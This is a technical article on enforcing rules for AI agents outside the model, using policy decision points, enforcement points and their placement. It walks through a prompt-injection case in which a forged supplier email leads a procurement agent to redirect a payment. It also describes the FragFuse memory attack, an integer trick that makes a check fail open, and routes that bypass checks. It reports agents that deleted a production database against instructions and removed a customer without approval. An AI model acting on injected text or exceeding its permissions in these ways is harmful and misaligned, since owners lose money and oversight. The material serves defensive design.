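# Architectural controls for AI agents: policy decision points, explicit control flows and constraints agents cannot override

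## What an agent does and why its rules are enforced outside the model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and software carries it out. The model can make mistakes, outsiders can manipulate it by planting text where it will read it, and training can leave it with the wrong aim. Architectural controls are limits that the surrounding software places on the agent, so that they hold even when the model goes wrong. One such control is the policy decision point, a component that receives a description of a proposed action and rules on it. Another is explicit control flow, in which code or a fixed plan sets the order of permitted steps, and data read later cannot change it. A non-overridable constraint is a limit that holds whatever the model outputs, because the agent cannot alter or avoid the mechanism that enforces it. Security engineers worked out much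 of the thinking behind these controls in the 1970s, for shared mainframes.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness assembles the context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a payment function with a supplier, an account and an amount. The harness runs the function using access keys that the agent's owner has supplied, adds the result to the context and passes the updated context to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness ends the loop.

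So the model never accesses the bank directly. It sends a request to other software, called the harness, and a check can run before the harness acts on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the harness a natural control point for this reason in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an engineer's guide to the risks, describes a conversation with a model as a single growing document. When a tool returns a result, the result goes into the same document as the developer's instructions. A harness may add a note that the result is for information only, but the note is just more text, and the model may still act on the enclosed text.

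### One email to a procurement agent

In this example, an agent reads supplier emails, looks up contracts and pays invoices under three rules set by its owner. It may pay registered suppliers up to $5,000 without approval, it needs a person's approval above that, and it may never take bank details from an email. The example is adapted from a scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May with agencies from four other countries. The attacker in the original scenario gets in through a compromised tool, whereas the attacker in this one only needs to send an email.

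Suppose the three rules exist only as sentences in the developer's instructions. A registered paper supplier is owed $4,800. Someone who appears to be from the supplier's accounts department emails to say that the firm has changed banks, gives a new account number and asks for the record to be updated before the invoice is paid. The agent fetches the email with one tool call, and the harness adds its text to the context. The model then outputs a call to change the supplier's bank details and another to pay the invoice, and the harness runs both.

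The payment breaks only the third rule, which no part of the software applied. The supplier is registered and the amount is under the limit, so no person sees the payment. The sequence doesn't look like a break-in either, because the sender stole no password and exploited no software flaw, and the bank's log records a genuine transfer by a program with permission to make it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

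Security engineers call this prompt injection, meaning that text in material the agent reads steers the model as if it were an instruction. In the supplier email, the injected text is worded as a routine business request. Other attackers hide their text from human readers. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email with concealed instructions to collect sensitive messages from the user's inbox and forward them to the sender.

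The name "prompt injection" misleads people by suggesting a likeness to SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the contents of the field as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models may never have such a remedy. A database treats instructions and data as different things, whereas a model only predicts what comes next in a run of text. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions, mark untrusted passages as data or scan for attacks, but on this account they are trying to add a distinction that the underlying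 technology lacks.

This argument is based on how models work rather than on measurement, and David C says only that injection "may never be totally mitigated". It does not imply that every attack succeeds or that training and marking are worthless, and the post recommends marking as a way to make attacks harder. But lowering the success rate does not block every attack. Sending email costs almost nothing, so a fraudster who fails ninety-nine times can try again with new wording.

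David C therefore prefers to treat the problem as one of a confused deputy, in which someone who lacks authority induces a program that legitimately has it to act on their behalf. The sender of the email cannot pay money out of the company's account but can get the agent to do it. Engineers can repair a conventional confused deputy, but a model is, in the post's phrase, "inherently confusable". Designers can only limit the damage, so they work on the assumption that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

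The post also describes a strict design rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista proposed in an online exchange. Under this rule, a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes information from that party. Applied literally, this would stop the procurement agent from paying any invoice in the same run in which it reads a supplier's email. That is safe but defeats much of the agent's purpose. Much of the engineering in this field is an attempt to get most of the safety while keeping the agent more useful.

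An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. The directorate classed the incident under goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. A filter for hostile text would not prevent this kind of failure, because the request is legitimate and the fault lies in how the model pursues it. A limit on which records the agent can change would still block the unwanted change.

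### Telling a model a rule and enforcing it

The obvious response to the supplier email is to write the third rule more firmly into the instructions, which *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. The IBM Research paper opens with a coding agent that had clear instructions from its user to change nothing but deleted a production database anyway, because no mechanism was in place to refuse the deletion.

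Baracaldo classifies rules by how precisely they can be defined and how firmly they can be enforced. Hard enforcement is deterministic, meaning that ordinary code gives the same ruling for the same input. Soft enforcement relies on a model, so its rulings are probabilistic. A vague rule, such as a ban on flattering the user, can only have soft enforcement, and Baracaldo accepts that as the best available. The mistake is to use soft enforcement for a precise rule when a hard mechanism exists. Developers can easily make this mistake because they can put any rule into a prompt and it will appear to work.

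The procurement agent's rules are all fairly precise, but some are harder to check than others. Code can look up a supplier in a register, compare an amount with $5,000, and hold a larger payment until a person approves it. The ban on using bank details from emails is harder to enforce, because an account number in a tool call doesn't show where it came from. One solution is a payment function that doesn't accept an account number as an argument and instead fetches it from the supplier register, which none of the agent's tools can edit. Another is to attach a provenance label, which records where a piece of data came from, and have the check read the label.

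Telling the model the rules is still useful. Baracaldo recommends it as guidance, since a model that has the rules in its context tends to propose better plans. The Frontier Model Forum adds that deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and suggests adding classifiers that flag likely attacks. That is sensible as long as the system doesn't rely on the classifiers to enforce its rules. An attack called FragFuse, which Baracaldo reviews, splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and scatters them among harmless content in an agent's long-term memory. It got past GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent, three guards that use models for at least some of their judgements.

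A deterministic check enforces a rule only as written, so a cap of $5,000 per payment allows ten payments of $4,900 unless the rule also limits the number of payments.

### Where the ideas come from

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, addressed the harder case of a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run programs. The panel's main requirement was to limit each program to the data and other programs that an external authority had authorised for the user running it. An agent influenced by a stranger's email is in much the same position as the malicious user's program, because it is already inside the system with valid credentials.

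The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Without complete analysis and testing, nobody can know that it meets the first two conditions.

These conditions are hard to meet, as the panel showed with GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended this check, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Controls on agents can fail in the same ways. If the procurement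 agent can edit the file that holds its payment limit, the mechanism is not tamper-proof. If it can also run arbitrary commands that reach the bank directly, payments can bypass the check. And if the check is itself a large language model, no one can test it completely.

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles, two of which recur throughout work on agents. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, since the authority may have changed since then. The procurement agent's fortieth payment of the day must therefore be checked as carefully as its first. Least privilege requires every program to run with only the permissions its job needs, which limits the harm from an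 accident or error. An agent that pays invoices doesn't need to rewrite supplier records, and if it lacks that permission, the fraudulent email can do much less harm.

A third principle, fail-safe defaults, covers actions that nobody anticipated. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, the system should refuse anything a rule doesn't expressly permit. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate work, and people complain quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all of these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that departs from one deserves careful review.

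Modern terminology separates deciding whether an action is allowed from enforcing that decision. OASIS, a standards body, defines both roles in version 3.0 of XACML (2013), its language for access-control policies. The policy decision point (PDP) evaluates the applicable policy and produces a decision. The policy enforcement point (PEP) requests that decision and enforces it. OASIS credits the terms to earlier work by two internet and systems-management groups, and matches them to two functions in a 1996 international standard. Separating the roles lets an organisation keep its rules in one place and enforce them in many. The finance department can lower the limit from $5,000 to $3,000 without anyone rewriting the payment software.

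The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built its model of network security around the same pair. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) splits the decision point into an engine that decides and an administrator that tells the enforcement point to open or close a connection. It uses an airport to explain why the position of the check matters. Passengers clear security once and then mingle in the departure area, where everyone is treated as trusted. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, so NIST advises moving checks as close as possible to whatever they protect.

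For an agent, that means placing the enforcement point between the tool call and the function that would carry it out. NIST's principles allow an organisation to grant access for a whole session, with further checks where policy requires them. That may suit an employee who logs in to a database, but it is too loose for the procurement agent, because an email that arrives mid-session can change what the agent does with access it already has.

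### Two test suites

Much of the evidence on these controls comes from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two collections of simulated tasks.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in mock workplaces, where they handle email, chat, travel bookings and banking while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. In the banking set, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The suite measures how often the agent completes its task, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code checks both by inspecting the final state of the mock systems, because an injection might also fool a model acting as judge. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard model on this suite and on the newer AgentDyn,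 where some third-party instructions are helpful, so a defence cannot succeed by ignoring them all. A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks tested. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence against any particular attack, and designed the suite so that others can add attacks aimed at a given defence.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a written company policy for a shop or an airline and has a second model play the customer, with no attacker involved. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer what they needed to know. The benchmark measures reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials scores 75% on a single attempt, but only about 54% for succeeding in both of two attempts.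 In a successor, τ²-bench, the customer can also use tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. Baracaldo points out that τ-bench puts the company's policy in the prompt, so the scores mostly measure how well a model follows rules it has only been told. Code enforces a few of the rules. The tool returns an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, but the booking goes through if the agent gets the free baggage allowance wrong.

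## How a policy decision point rules on one action

A policy decision point moves rules like the airline's out of the prompt and applies them to each tool call before it runs. Suppose the procurement agent's paper supplier has sent a genuine invoice for $4,800, and the model outputs a call to pay it. The enforcement point holds the call, sends the decision point a message describing it, and waits for a ruling. The decision point's only information about the payment is this message and any records it can look up.

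### What the request contains

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, documents the message for Oathpost, a governance system that Shaw built and tested. For the paper invoice, a request with the same kinds of field might look like this:

| Field | Value for this payment | Where the value should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling | The procurement agent, with the role "accounts payable" and a valid login token | Enforcement point |
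| On whose behalf | The finance manager who started the run | Enforcement point |
| Tool | Pay invoice | Model |
| Arguments | Supplier 2207, invoice 8841, $4,800 | Model |
| Target | The address of the bank's payment service | Enforcement point |
| Context | Time of day, session number | Enforcement point |
| Recent calls | Two payments in the past hour, neither identical to this one | Counters outside the model |

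The last column matters because an attacker who controls the model controls everything the model writes. If the model filled in the caller's role, an email containing injected instructions could give the agent the finance director's role. For the same reason, Oathpost reads from the policy whether to enforce a role's rules or only log the results, and ignores any setting the caller claims.

The model has to supply the tool and the arguments, and for most arguments this is safe. If a manipulated model writes $4,800 instead of $48,000, it only reduces the payment, because the payment function will use the same number. It is not safe for the model to supply an argument that only describes the action. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that may reply to a customer without review if its confidence is at least 0.9. Ordinary code compares the confidence score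 with 0.9 in the same way every time, but the score is one of the arguments the model proposes, so a manipulated model can write 0.95. The decision point should therefore look up whether supplier 2207 is registered instead of relying on an argument from the model.

Products from different vendors need a common format for these requests. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation standard usually called AuthZEN, defines one with a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. The standard is not specific to agents and leaves open which field should identify the agent. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) describes a draft mapping for agent tools that makes the human user the subject and puts the agent's identifier in the context. With this mapping, a rule that checks only the subject would give the agent every permission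 its user has. Shaw's example request instead names the agent as the caller and records any delegation separately.

### From request to ruling

Jin and colleagues built Agentao, a runtime for agents on a user's own machine, and define its ruling as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the state of the run and P the policy in force. PROMPT means that the call waits for a person to review it, so "review" would be a clearer name. An email can influence which tool and arguments the model proposes, but it cannot change the function that checks them. In a service that many agents share, the state must also include which agent is calling and on whose behalf.

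For the paper invoice, the state includes the supplier's current status in the register. The supplier is active, $4,800 is within the $5,000 limit, and the call contains no account number because the payment function doesn't accept one. The policy decision point therefore allows the payment. An invoice for $5,200 from the same supplier would go to review, and the agent could not pay an unregistered firm at all.

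Oathpost checks every rule and reports a pass, a fail or "not applicable" for each, so a denial lists all its reasons. Its rules cover the caller's identity, the tools a role may use, argument limits, permitted destinations, call frequency and delegated authority. One of Shaw's frequency rules treats three identical calls within five minutes as a loop, which could catch an agent that keeps retrying a payment after a slow response from the bank. Oathpost can also require changes to the arguments, such as removing an access key before the call goes out.

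Agentao instead stops at the first rule that matches. It checks built-in bans first, then the restrictions of a read-only mode, prohibitions for the current run, the owner's rules and finally the presets of the chosen mode. When no rule matches, the call goes to review if the developer marked the tool as needing confirmation, and otherwise it runs. This last step is permissive, although Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative and it does reject unknown tools and malformed calls. A developer who adds a refund tool and forgets to mark it lets the agent issue refunds in any mode whose rules don't cover that tool.

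Amazon's cloud business, AWS, documents the opposite default for AgentCore Policy, its decision service for agents. The service denies a request unless a policy permits it, and a single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, and it is the better choice for a tool that moves money.

The decision point then records the ruling. Oathpost writes the record before it sends the answer, so if it crashes between the two steps, the ruling is on record but no payment is made. Each record includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable. Agentao's design requires three events for every call that runs, in this order: the ruling, the start of the call, and its completion or failure. An investigator needs all three, since an "allow" ruling doesn't show that the bank accepted the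 transfer. When Agentao denies a call, it returns a message telling the model not to attempt the same thing by other means. That message is only guidance, so the next attempt needs its own ruling.

### Review as a third ruling

Allow and deny are enough for the $4,800 invoice but not for one of $12,000, which the owner wants the agent to be able to pay only after a person has looked at it. With just those two rulings, the owner would have to raise the limit for everything or handle every large invoice outside the system.

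Organisations have always had approvals, but the OpenID Foundation (2026) argues that agents change how often and how quickly they come up. In a conventional application, a person who needed approval left the program to get it and then came back. Agents find tools as they run and pursue goals instead of following fixed scripts, so they regularly reach actions that the policy cannot authorise yet. The foundation gives the example of an agent that attempts a vendor payment above a threshold.

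Agentao makes review a separate value, but AuthZEN's decision field can only be true or false. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) is a draft extension that works within that limit. The decision stays false, but the response can carry an extra object that marks the denial as "requestable" and gives the enforcement point's deadline for requesting approval. This is safer than adding a third value, because an enforcement point that doesn't recognise the object still receives false and blocks the payment, whereas one that receives an unfamiliar value might do anything.

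The two designs also differ after a person approves an action. In McGuinness's draft, the enforcement point must send a new request, and the decision point rules again. Agentao runs the approved call without a second ruling. Skipping the second ruling is reasonable when a user approves within seconds, but not when a manager approves on Monday a payment the agent proposed on Friday, because the supplier's status may have changed over the weekend.

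Some designs have more than three rulings. McGuinness describes one, Autonomous Action Runtime Management, that adds "modify" and separates "step-up", where a person must approve, from "defer", where the action waits for more context. More rulings let an owner express more, but every enforcement point has to handle each of them correctly. A review is also only useful if someone can respond. Jin and colleagues describe an agent that a scheduler starts unattended, whose owner has to decide beforehand which tools it may use and how someone will learn of a failed run.

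### Why a cached "allow" goes stale

A busy enforcement point could save time by reusing rulings, but a stored ruling can become outdated. Suppose it stores each "allow" for an hour, filed under the tool and the supplier. At 9:00 the decision point allows payment of the paper supplier's $4,800 invoice. At 9:20 the supplier telephones to say that someone has broken into its email and is sending false invoices, and the finance department suspends the supplier in the register. At 9:25 the agent proposes to pay a new invoice for $4,600 in the supplier's name. The enforcement point finds the 9:00 ruling and pays without contacting the decision point.

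In Jin and colleagues' notation, the state Σ has changed while the tool and policy have not, and a ruling on one state is no evidence about another. The same failure occurs if the owner lowers the limit to $3,000 at 9:20, since that changes the policy P. The cache also ignores the amount, so it would release $48,000 based on a ruling about $4,800. Storing rulings under the full set of arguments would fix the problem with amounts, but the cache would then almost never help, since each invoice has its own number. Caching makes more sense for repeated, harmless calls, such as reading the same contract ten times in one run.

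Rulings that depend on call counts are especially hard to cache, because each payment changes the count used for the next ruling. Call limits can also fail when requests are grouped. AuthZEN lets an enforcement point send many requests in one message, and Gazitt and colleagues specify that the decision point treats them as independent and may evaluate them in parallel. If the agent submits twelve payments together under a limit of three an hour, each could be approved as if it were the first. The enforcement point should request a ruling on each such payment only after the previous one has been counted.

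To rule on a sequence of actions, the decision point needs a record of earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules for AgentCore that can require an earlier approval, limit how often an action runs within a period, or keep a running total below a threshold. These would stop the agent from making ten payments of $4,900 in a row. The record covers only one session, though, so if the agent starts a new session for each invoice, the total would have to be kept somewhere else.

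In another example, AWS permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned earlier in the session, so the agent cannot pay an account number it made up. This may not protect against the fraudulent supplier email. If the lookup tool works on any account, a manipulated agent can look up the fraudster's account first and then pay it. Requiring a lookup in the supplier register, by supplier rather than by account number, would be a much stronger condition.

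Even a fresh ruling can be wrong if it relies on old facts. A decision point that reads a nightly copy of the supplier register would still have allowed the 9:25 payment. The finance department could also suspend the supplier in the brief interval between the ruling and the transfer. To eliminate that interval, the payment service would have to check the supplier's status and commit the payment as a single operation.

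### One central service or many local copies

Now suppose the company has thirty agents across purchasing, travel and customer refunds. With a central decision point, a new limit applies to every agent from its next request, and the finance department can suspend a supplier or an agent just as quickly. After a fraud, an investigator can search one log for any agent's payments to a particular supplier. The service can also add up spending across all the agents.

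The most obvious drawback is delay. Shaw timed Oathpost on one laptop. The median ruling took 39.5 milliseconds when the check ran inside the agent's own program and 91.8 milliseconds when it ran in a gateway in front of a tool server. The slowest one per cent took at least 68.1 and 139.9 milliseconds respectively. These times include evaluation by two separate rule engines and a database write for the audit record, but not travel over a real network, which a remote service would add.

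Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that the engine in Microsoft's toolkit makes 99 per cent of its rulings in less than 0.1 milliseconds. That is several hundred times faster than Oathpost's median, but the two numbers probably describe different amounts of work. Shaw timed a complete exchange with a separate service, including the record, while 0.1 milliseconds allows for little more than evaluating rules in memory. A company cannot predict the delay in its own network from either figure, and Jin and colleagues did not measure Agentao's overhead.

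The delay hardly matters for a procurement agent. At Oathpost's slower median, rulings would add about 18 seconds to a run with 200 tool calls, and the model often takes seconds to propose a single call. Local rulings are more useful for an agent that opens thousands of small files.

A more serious drawback is that a distant service may lack information that was available where the call was made. Gazitt and colleagues note that many decision services keep no state and expect the enforcement point to send every relevant attribute. Under their standard, the decision point must trust what it receives. Shaw shows how this can go wrong without an attack. If a request reaches Oathpost with no target, the service marks a rule about destinations as "not applicable" and lets the call through, even when the rule lists the only permitted destinations. An owner could write such a list, deploy a gateway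 that doesn't pass targets on, and have no control over destinations. Someone would have to read the log to see that the rule did not apply. It would be safer to treat a missing field as a failed check whenever a rule depends on that field.

Alternatively, one team can publish the rules centrally, and each agent's host can run a small engine that applies a local copy. Rulings are then fast and continue when the central service is down. But a revocation takes effect only when the copy next updates, so if copies refresh every five minutes, an agent can keep paying a suspended supplier for up to five minutes. And if three copies each enforce a limit of five payments a day without sharing their counts, the agents can make fifteen in total.

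The better arrangement depends on the data a rule needs. A local copy can apply the $5,000 limit because the amount is in the request. Supplier status and spending totals change elsewhere, so they belong in a central service, or at least in a shared record that each local engine reads when it rules. A sensible setup for the procurement agent would rule on contract lookups locally and send every payment to the central service.

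### When no ruling arrives

A central service will sometimes be unreachable, and the enforcement point must then either refuse the call it is holding (fail closed) or let it proceed (fail open). This setting is separate from default-deny, which covers requests that reach the decision point but match no rule. AuthZEN specifies that the decision point returns false for a request it cannot evaluate, but a crashed service returns nothing, so the enforcement point's own setting determines what happens.

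The case for failing open is that a fault in a safety check shouldn't stop a business from working. When thirty agents depend on one service, failing closed means one outage stops all thirty. But failing open lets anyone who can crash or overload the decision point switch off every rule at once. If the system fails closed, the same attacker can delay invoices but cannot get a forbidden payment through.

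Oathpost fails open by default and raises an alert, even for roles whose rules it is supposed to enforce. Shaw found a way for an agent to make it fail open without an outage. A check built into a coding agent could not process whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, and it stopped before contacting the decision point. It then refused the call if the session was fail-closed, but in a fail-open session it gave no verdict and only added one to a counter of missing records. A manipulated model could therefore avoid a ruling by putting one such number in the call's arguments. Shaw demonstrated this on the checking component alone, with a stand-in for the decision point, and in practice the coding agent's own permission settings might still have stopped the call.

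Shaw concludes that nobody should treat Oathpost's enforcement as a control until the fail mode is set to closed. Oathpost also evaluates each request with two independently written engines and returns no ruling if they disagree about which rules fail. This protects against a faulty engine only if the fail mode is closed, so that the enforcement point refuses calls that have no ruling.

An owner can choose a different setting for each tool. If the procurement agent reads a contract during an outage, the harm is probably small and an alert may be enough. Payments should wait, because a supplier can usually tolerate being paid an hour late, but a company may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

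### Three deployed designs

AgentCore Policy follows the central model. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, developers attach policies to a gateway, and the service evaluates each tool call that passes through it, outside the agent's code. The service logs every decision in AWS's monitoring system. The policies are written in Cedar, a language that AWS created. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* illustrates the form of a request with a rule for refunds, in which the user is the principal, the refund tool is the action and the gateway is the resource. The rule reads the refund amount from the tool's arguments. The stated requirement allows refunds of $500 or less, but the printed rule permits only amounts below $500, so the service would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

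Owners can find such mistakes before they cause trouble by running a policy in log-only mode. The service evaluates the policy on real requests alongside the active policies and reports what it would have done, but the policy does not affect the ruling. The product became generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Two more regions followed in August, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore expands to two new regions* (2026).

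Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is closer to the local model. Microsoft (2026) released it as open-source software on 2 April, with integrations for several popular agent frameworks. Developers install it as a code library and can start with the policy engine alone, then add other packages as needed, such as one for agent identity. The engine, called Agent OS, intercepts each action before it runs. It is stateless (it keeps no memory between requests), so a rule about recent payments would need counts from another source. Microsoft's account of the architecture describes version 3.0.0 as a public preview with nine packages, up from seven at launch.

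Putting a library in every agent brings back the problem of keeping many copies consistent. Microsoft has since added a module called Agent Control Specification, built around a file that defines where, when and how a system evaluates and enforces its policies. The file does not depend on the agent framework or the engine that holds the rules, so a company could in principle move it between agents built in different ways. A common file makes the copies consistent in design, but the company still has to update every copy.

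AuthZEN is an interface and contains no rule engine. It lets a company replace its decision point without rewriting its enforcement points, or use products from two vendors together. Gazitt and colleagues require a secure connection between the enforcement point and the decision point. They also recommend that the decision point authenticate the caller, partly because an outsider could otherwise work out the policy by sending many trial requests. The decision point may also sign its answers, which protects them when they pass through intermediaries.

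The core interface became final in January 2026, and the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification* (2025) explains that a final specification is not open to further revision. The Dutch government has its own version, Logius' *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*. The parts written for agents are less mature. McGuinness's approval extension dates from June 2026, and Tulshibagwale and Olivier announced their tool mapping as a draft in July. A company can therefore rely on a stable standard for yes-or-no rulings, but to exchange a "review" between different vendors' products, it must build on a draft or write its own integration.

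## Where actions are intercepted, and what escapes the check

A ruling constrains an action only if the action can't happen without it. For example, the procurement agent's $5,000 limit covers only payments made through the checked payment function. Designers can put the enforcement point in the agent's own program, in front of its tools, on the network, in the operating system or in the service that the action affects. The location determines which actions require a ruling and how much information the decision point receives about each.

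### Inside the agent's program

The easiest place to intercept an action is the harness. Many agent frameworks let a developer register a hook, a piece of code that runs before each tool call and can stop it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks in production use for Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI. The hook runs after the model has written the call, so it still checks a payment even if an email persuaded the model to request it.

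A check inside the agent has access to the most information. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares four placements and notes that a check there can read the user's original request, the whole conversation and the agent's memory. A rule could then hold a payment because the user had asked only for a summary of unpaid invoices.

The hook covers only the calls that developers have connected to it, and it runs in the same program as the agent. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that nothing in the operating system prevents an agent that controls this program from skipping the check. Errico rates this placement's resistance to bypass as medium, the lowest among the placements a company can run itself.

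A company that rents a finished agent from a vendor can write rules for the agent but can't add code to it, so it has to trust the vendor to enforce them. The vendor has to offer a hook, send every tool call through it, and wait for the answer before running the call.

### In front of the tool servers

Tool developers once had to write a separate adapter for each agent framework they supported. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to standardize how AI applications connect with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under MCP, a tool server offers a set of functions and describes the arguments each one takes. The harness fetches these descriptions, shows them to the model and sends the model's tool calls to the server in a standard format. The procurement agent might use one server for email, another for contracts and a third for payments.

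Every MCP tool call has the same form, so a single gateway between the harness and the servers can check them all, whichever framework the agent uses. The gateway runs outside the agent's process, and the developer only has to change the address the agent connects to. MCP does not require such a check.

A gateway is useful only if the agent can't contact the tool servers directly. In the design that *Mandato* (2026) describes, the servers accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity, so a call that bypasses the gateway fails. A gateway doesn't cover actions that don't involve those servers. Errico's examples include direct web requests, database connections, local file access and shell commands. The gateway also doesn't receive the user's original request unless the harness passes it on.

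The latest revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, removes sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026), which complicates rules that depend on earlier calls. A server that needs to link several calls now issues a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. A gateway that kept a running total of payments per session now needs another way to group them. The agent's authenticated identity would be safer than the handle, because the model writes the arguments. The revision also puts the tool's name in a header, so network equipment can route a request without reading its contents (mcp.directory, *MCP 2026-07-28*). The header would be enough to block a tool outright, but a gateway still has to read the message body to apply a rule about the amount.

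### On the network, in the operating system and at the target

A proxy on the agent's network path can check traffic from an agent whose code the company doesn't control. It works well for rules about destinations. If the network blocks all other routes out, the agent can reach only the addresses on the proxy's list. But a proxy receives web requests, not tool calls, so it has to infer from an address and a block of data that the agent is, for example, paying invoice 8841. It also can't check actions that take place entirely on the agent's own machine.

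The operating system's kernel, its innermost part, handles every file a program opens, every connection it makes and every program it starts. A check there also covers activity that isn't a tool call, and Errico rates this placement the most resistant to bypass. The kernel, however, has very little information about what an action means. It can record that the agent's process connected to the bank, but not whether the payment was for $480 or $48,000, because the connection is encrypted.

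The target service is the last place where an action can be checked. If the bank refuses any transfer above $5,000 from the agent's account without a second signature, the limit holds whether the payment comes from the payment function, a script or a stolen key. This is the strongest position for a rule that the bank can apply. But the bank can't see the emails the agent has read, so it can't tell whether an account number came from the supplier register or from a fraudster. Errico recommends checks at the target when a vendor's agent offers no hooks, since the company using it may still control the services it calls.

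*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and derives which of eight arrangements would check each path. A gateway for remote tool servers checks one path. Routing local tool servers through it as well raises that to three, and the harness's own permission system checks five. A kernel check could cover 13 without conditions.

Five paths bypass every check outside the kernel, even when a company combines a hook with a gateway. They include background processes that keep running after the approved call returns, and jobs that the agent hands to another program to run later. The gateway gives the decision point more information about the calls that the hook already intercepts.

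The team then replayed 15 fixed actions, without a model, and used a separate kernel sensor to record their actual effects. With a hook and a gateway together, every tool call received a ruling, but the other eight actions took effect without one. ActPlane, the kernel control they tested, checked only seven of the 15 actions, far fewer than its position in the kernel allows. It missed every tool call because it had no hook for those channels. The 15 actions represent only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the comparison relies on analysis of the designs.

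An operator can at least confirm that a check works before relying on it. Toyoda and colleagues begin each run with an action that the policy must deny, and continue only once the enforcement point has refused and recorded it. *Permission Denied* (2026) applies the same idea to the limits on a coding agent's environment. Automated tests check each limit, including by attempting to evade it, and the agent cannot start if any test fails.

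### One policy at four interception points

Companies often intercept agents' actions at several points and expect a policy to have the same effect at each. Shaw tested whether it does on Oathpost, which has four interception points that query the same decision point: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's code, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a hook in a coding agent.

Shaw sent 180 cases from Oathpost's test suite and 1,360 generated cases through the four points, with the wrapper as the baseline. The generated cases contained values that different programs often interpret differently, such as very large numbers, unusual spellings of network addresses and letters that look alike. For each case, Shaw compared the ruling, the verdict of every rule, any changes to the arguments and the audit record. A dummy tool behind each of the other three points recorded whether the call ran.

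When another interception point could carry a case, its result matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons of each full run. In five further cases, the coding agent's hook produced no ruling because of the fault with large whole numbers described earlier.

The more serious finding is that many cases could not receive a ruling at the other points. The table shows how many cases received a ruling at each point, for Oathpost's six groups of rules.

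| Rule group | Wrapper | MCP gateway | Network proxy | Coding-agent hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's identity | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Permitted tools | 35 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Argument limits | 266 | 266 | 266 | 261 |
| Destinations | 859 | 3 | 831 | 3 |
| Call frequency | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Delegated authority | 336 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| All cases | 1,540 | 345 | 1,173 | 347 |

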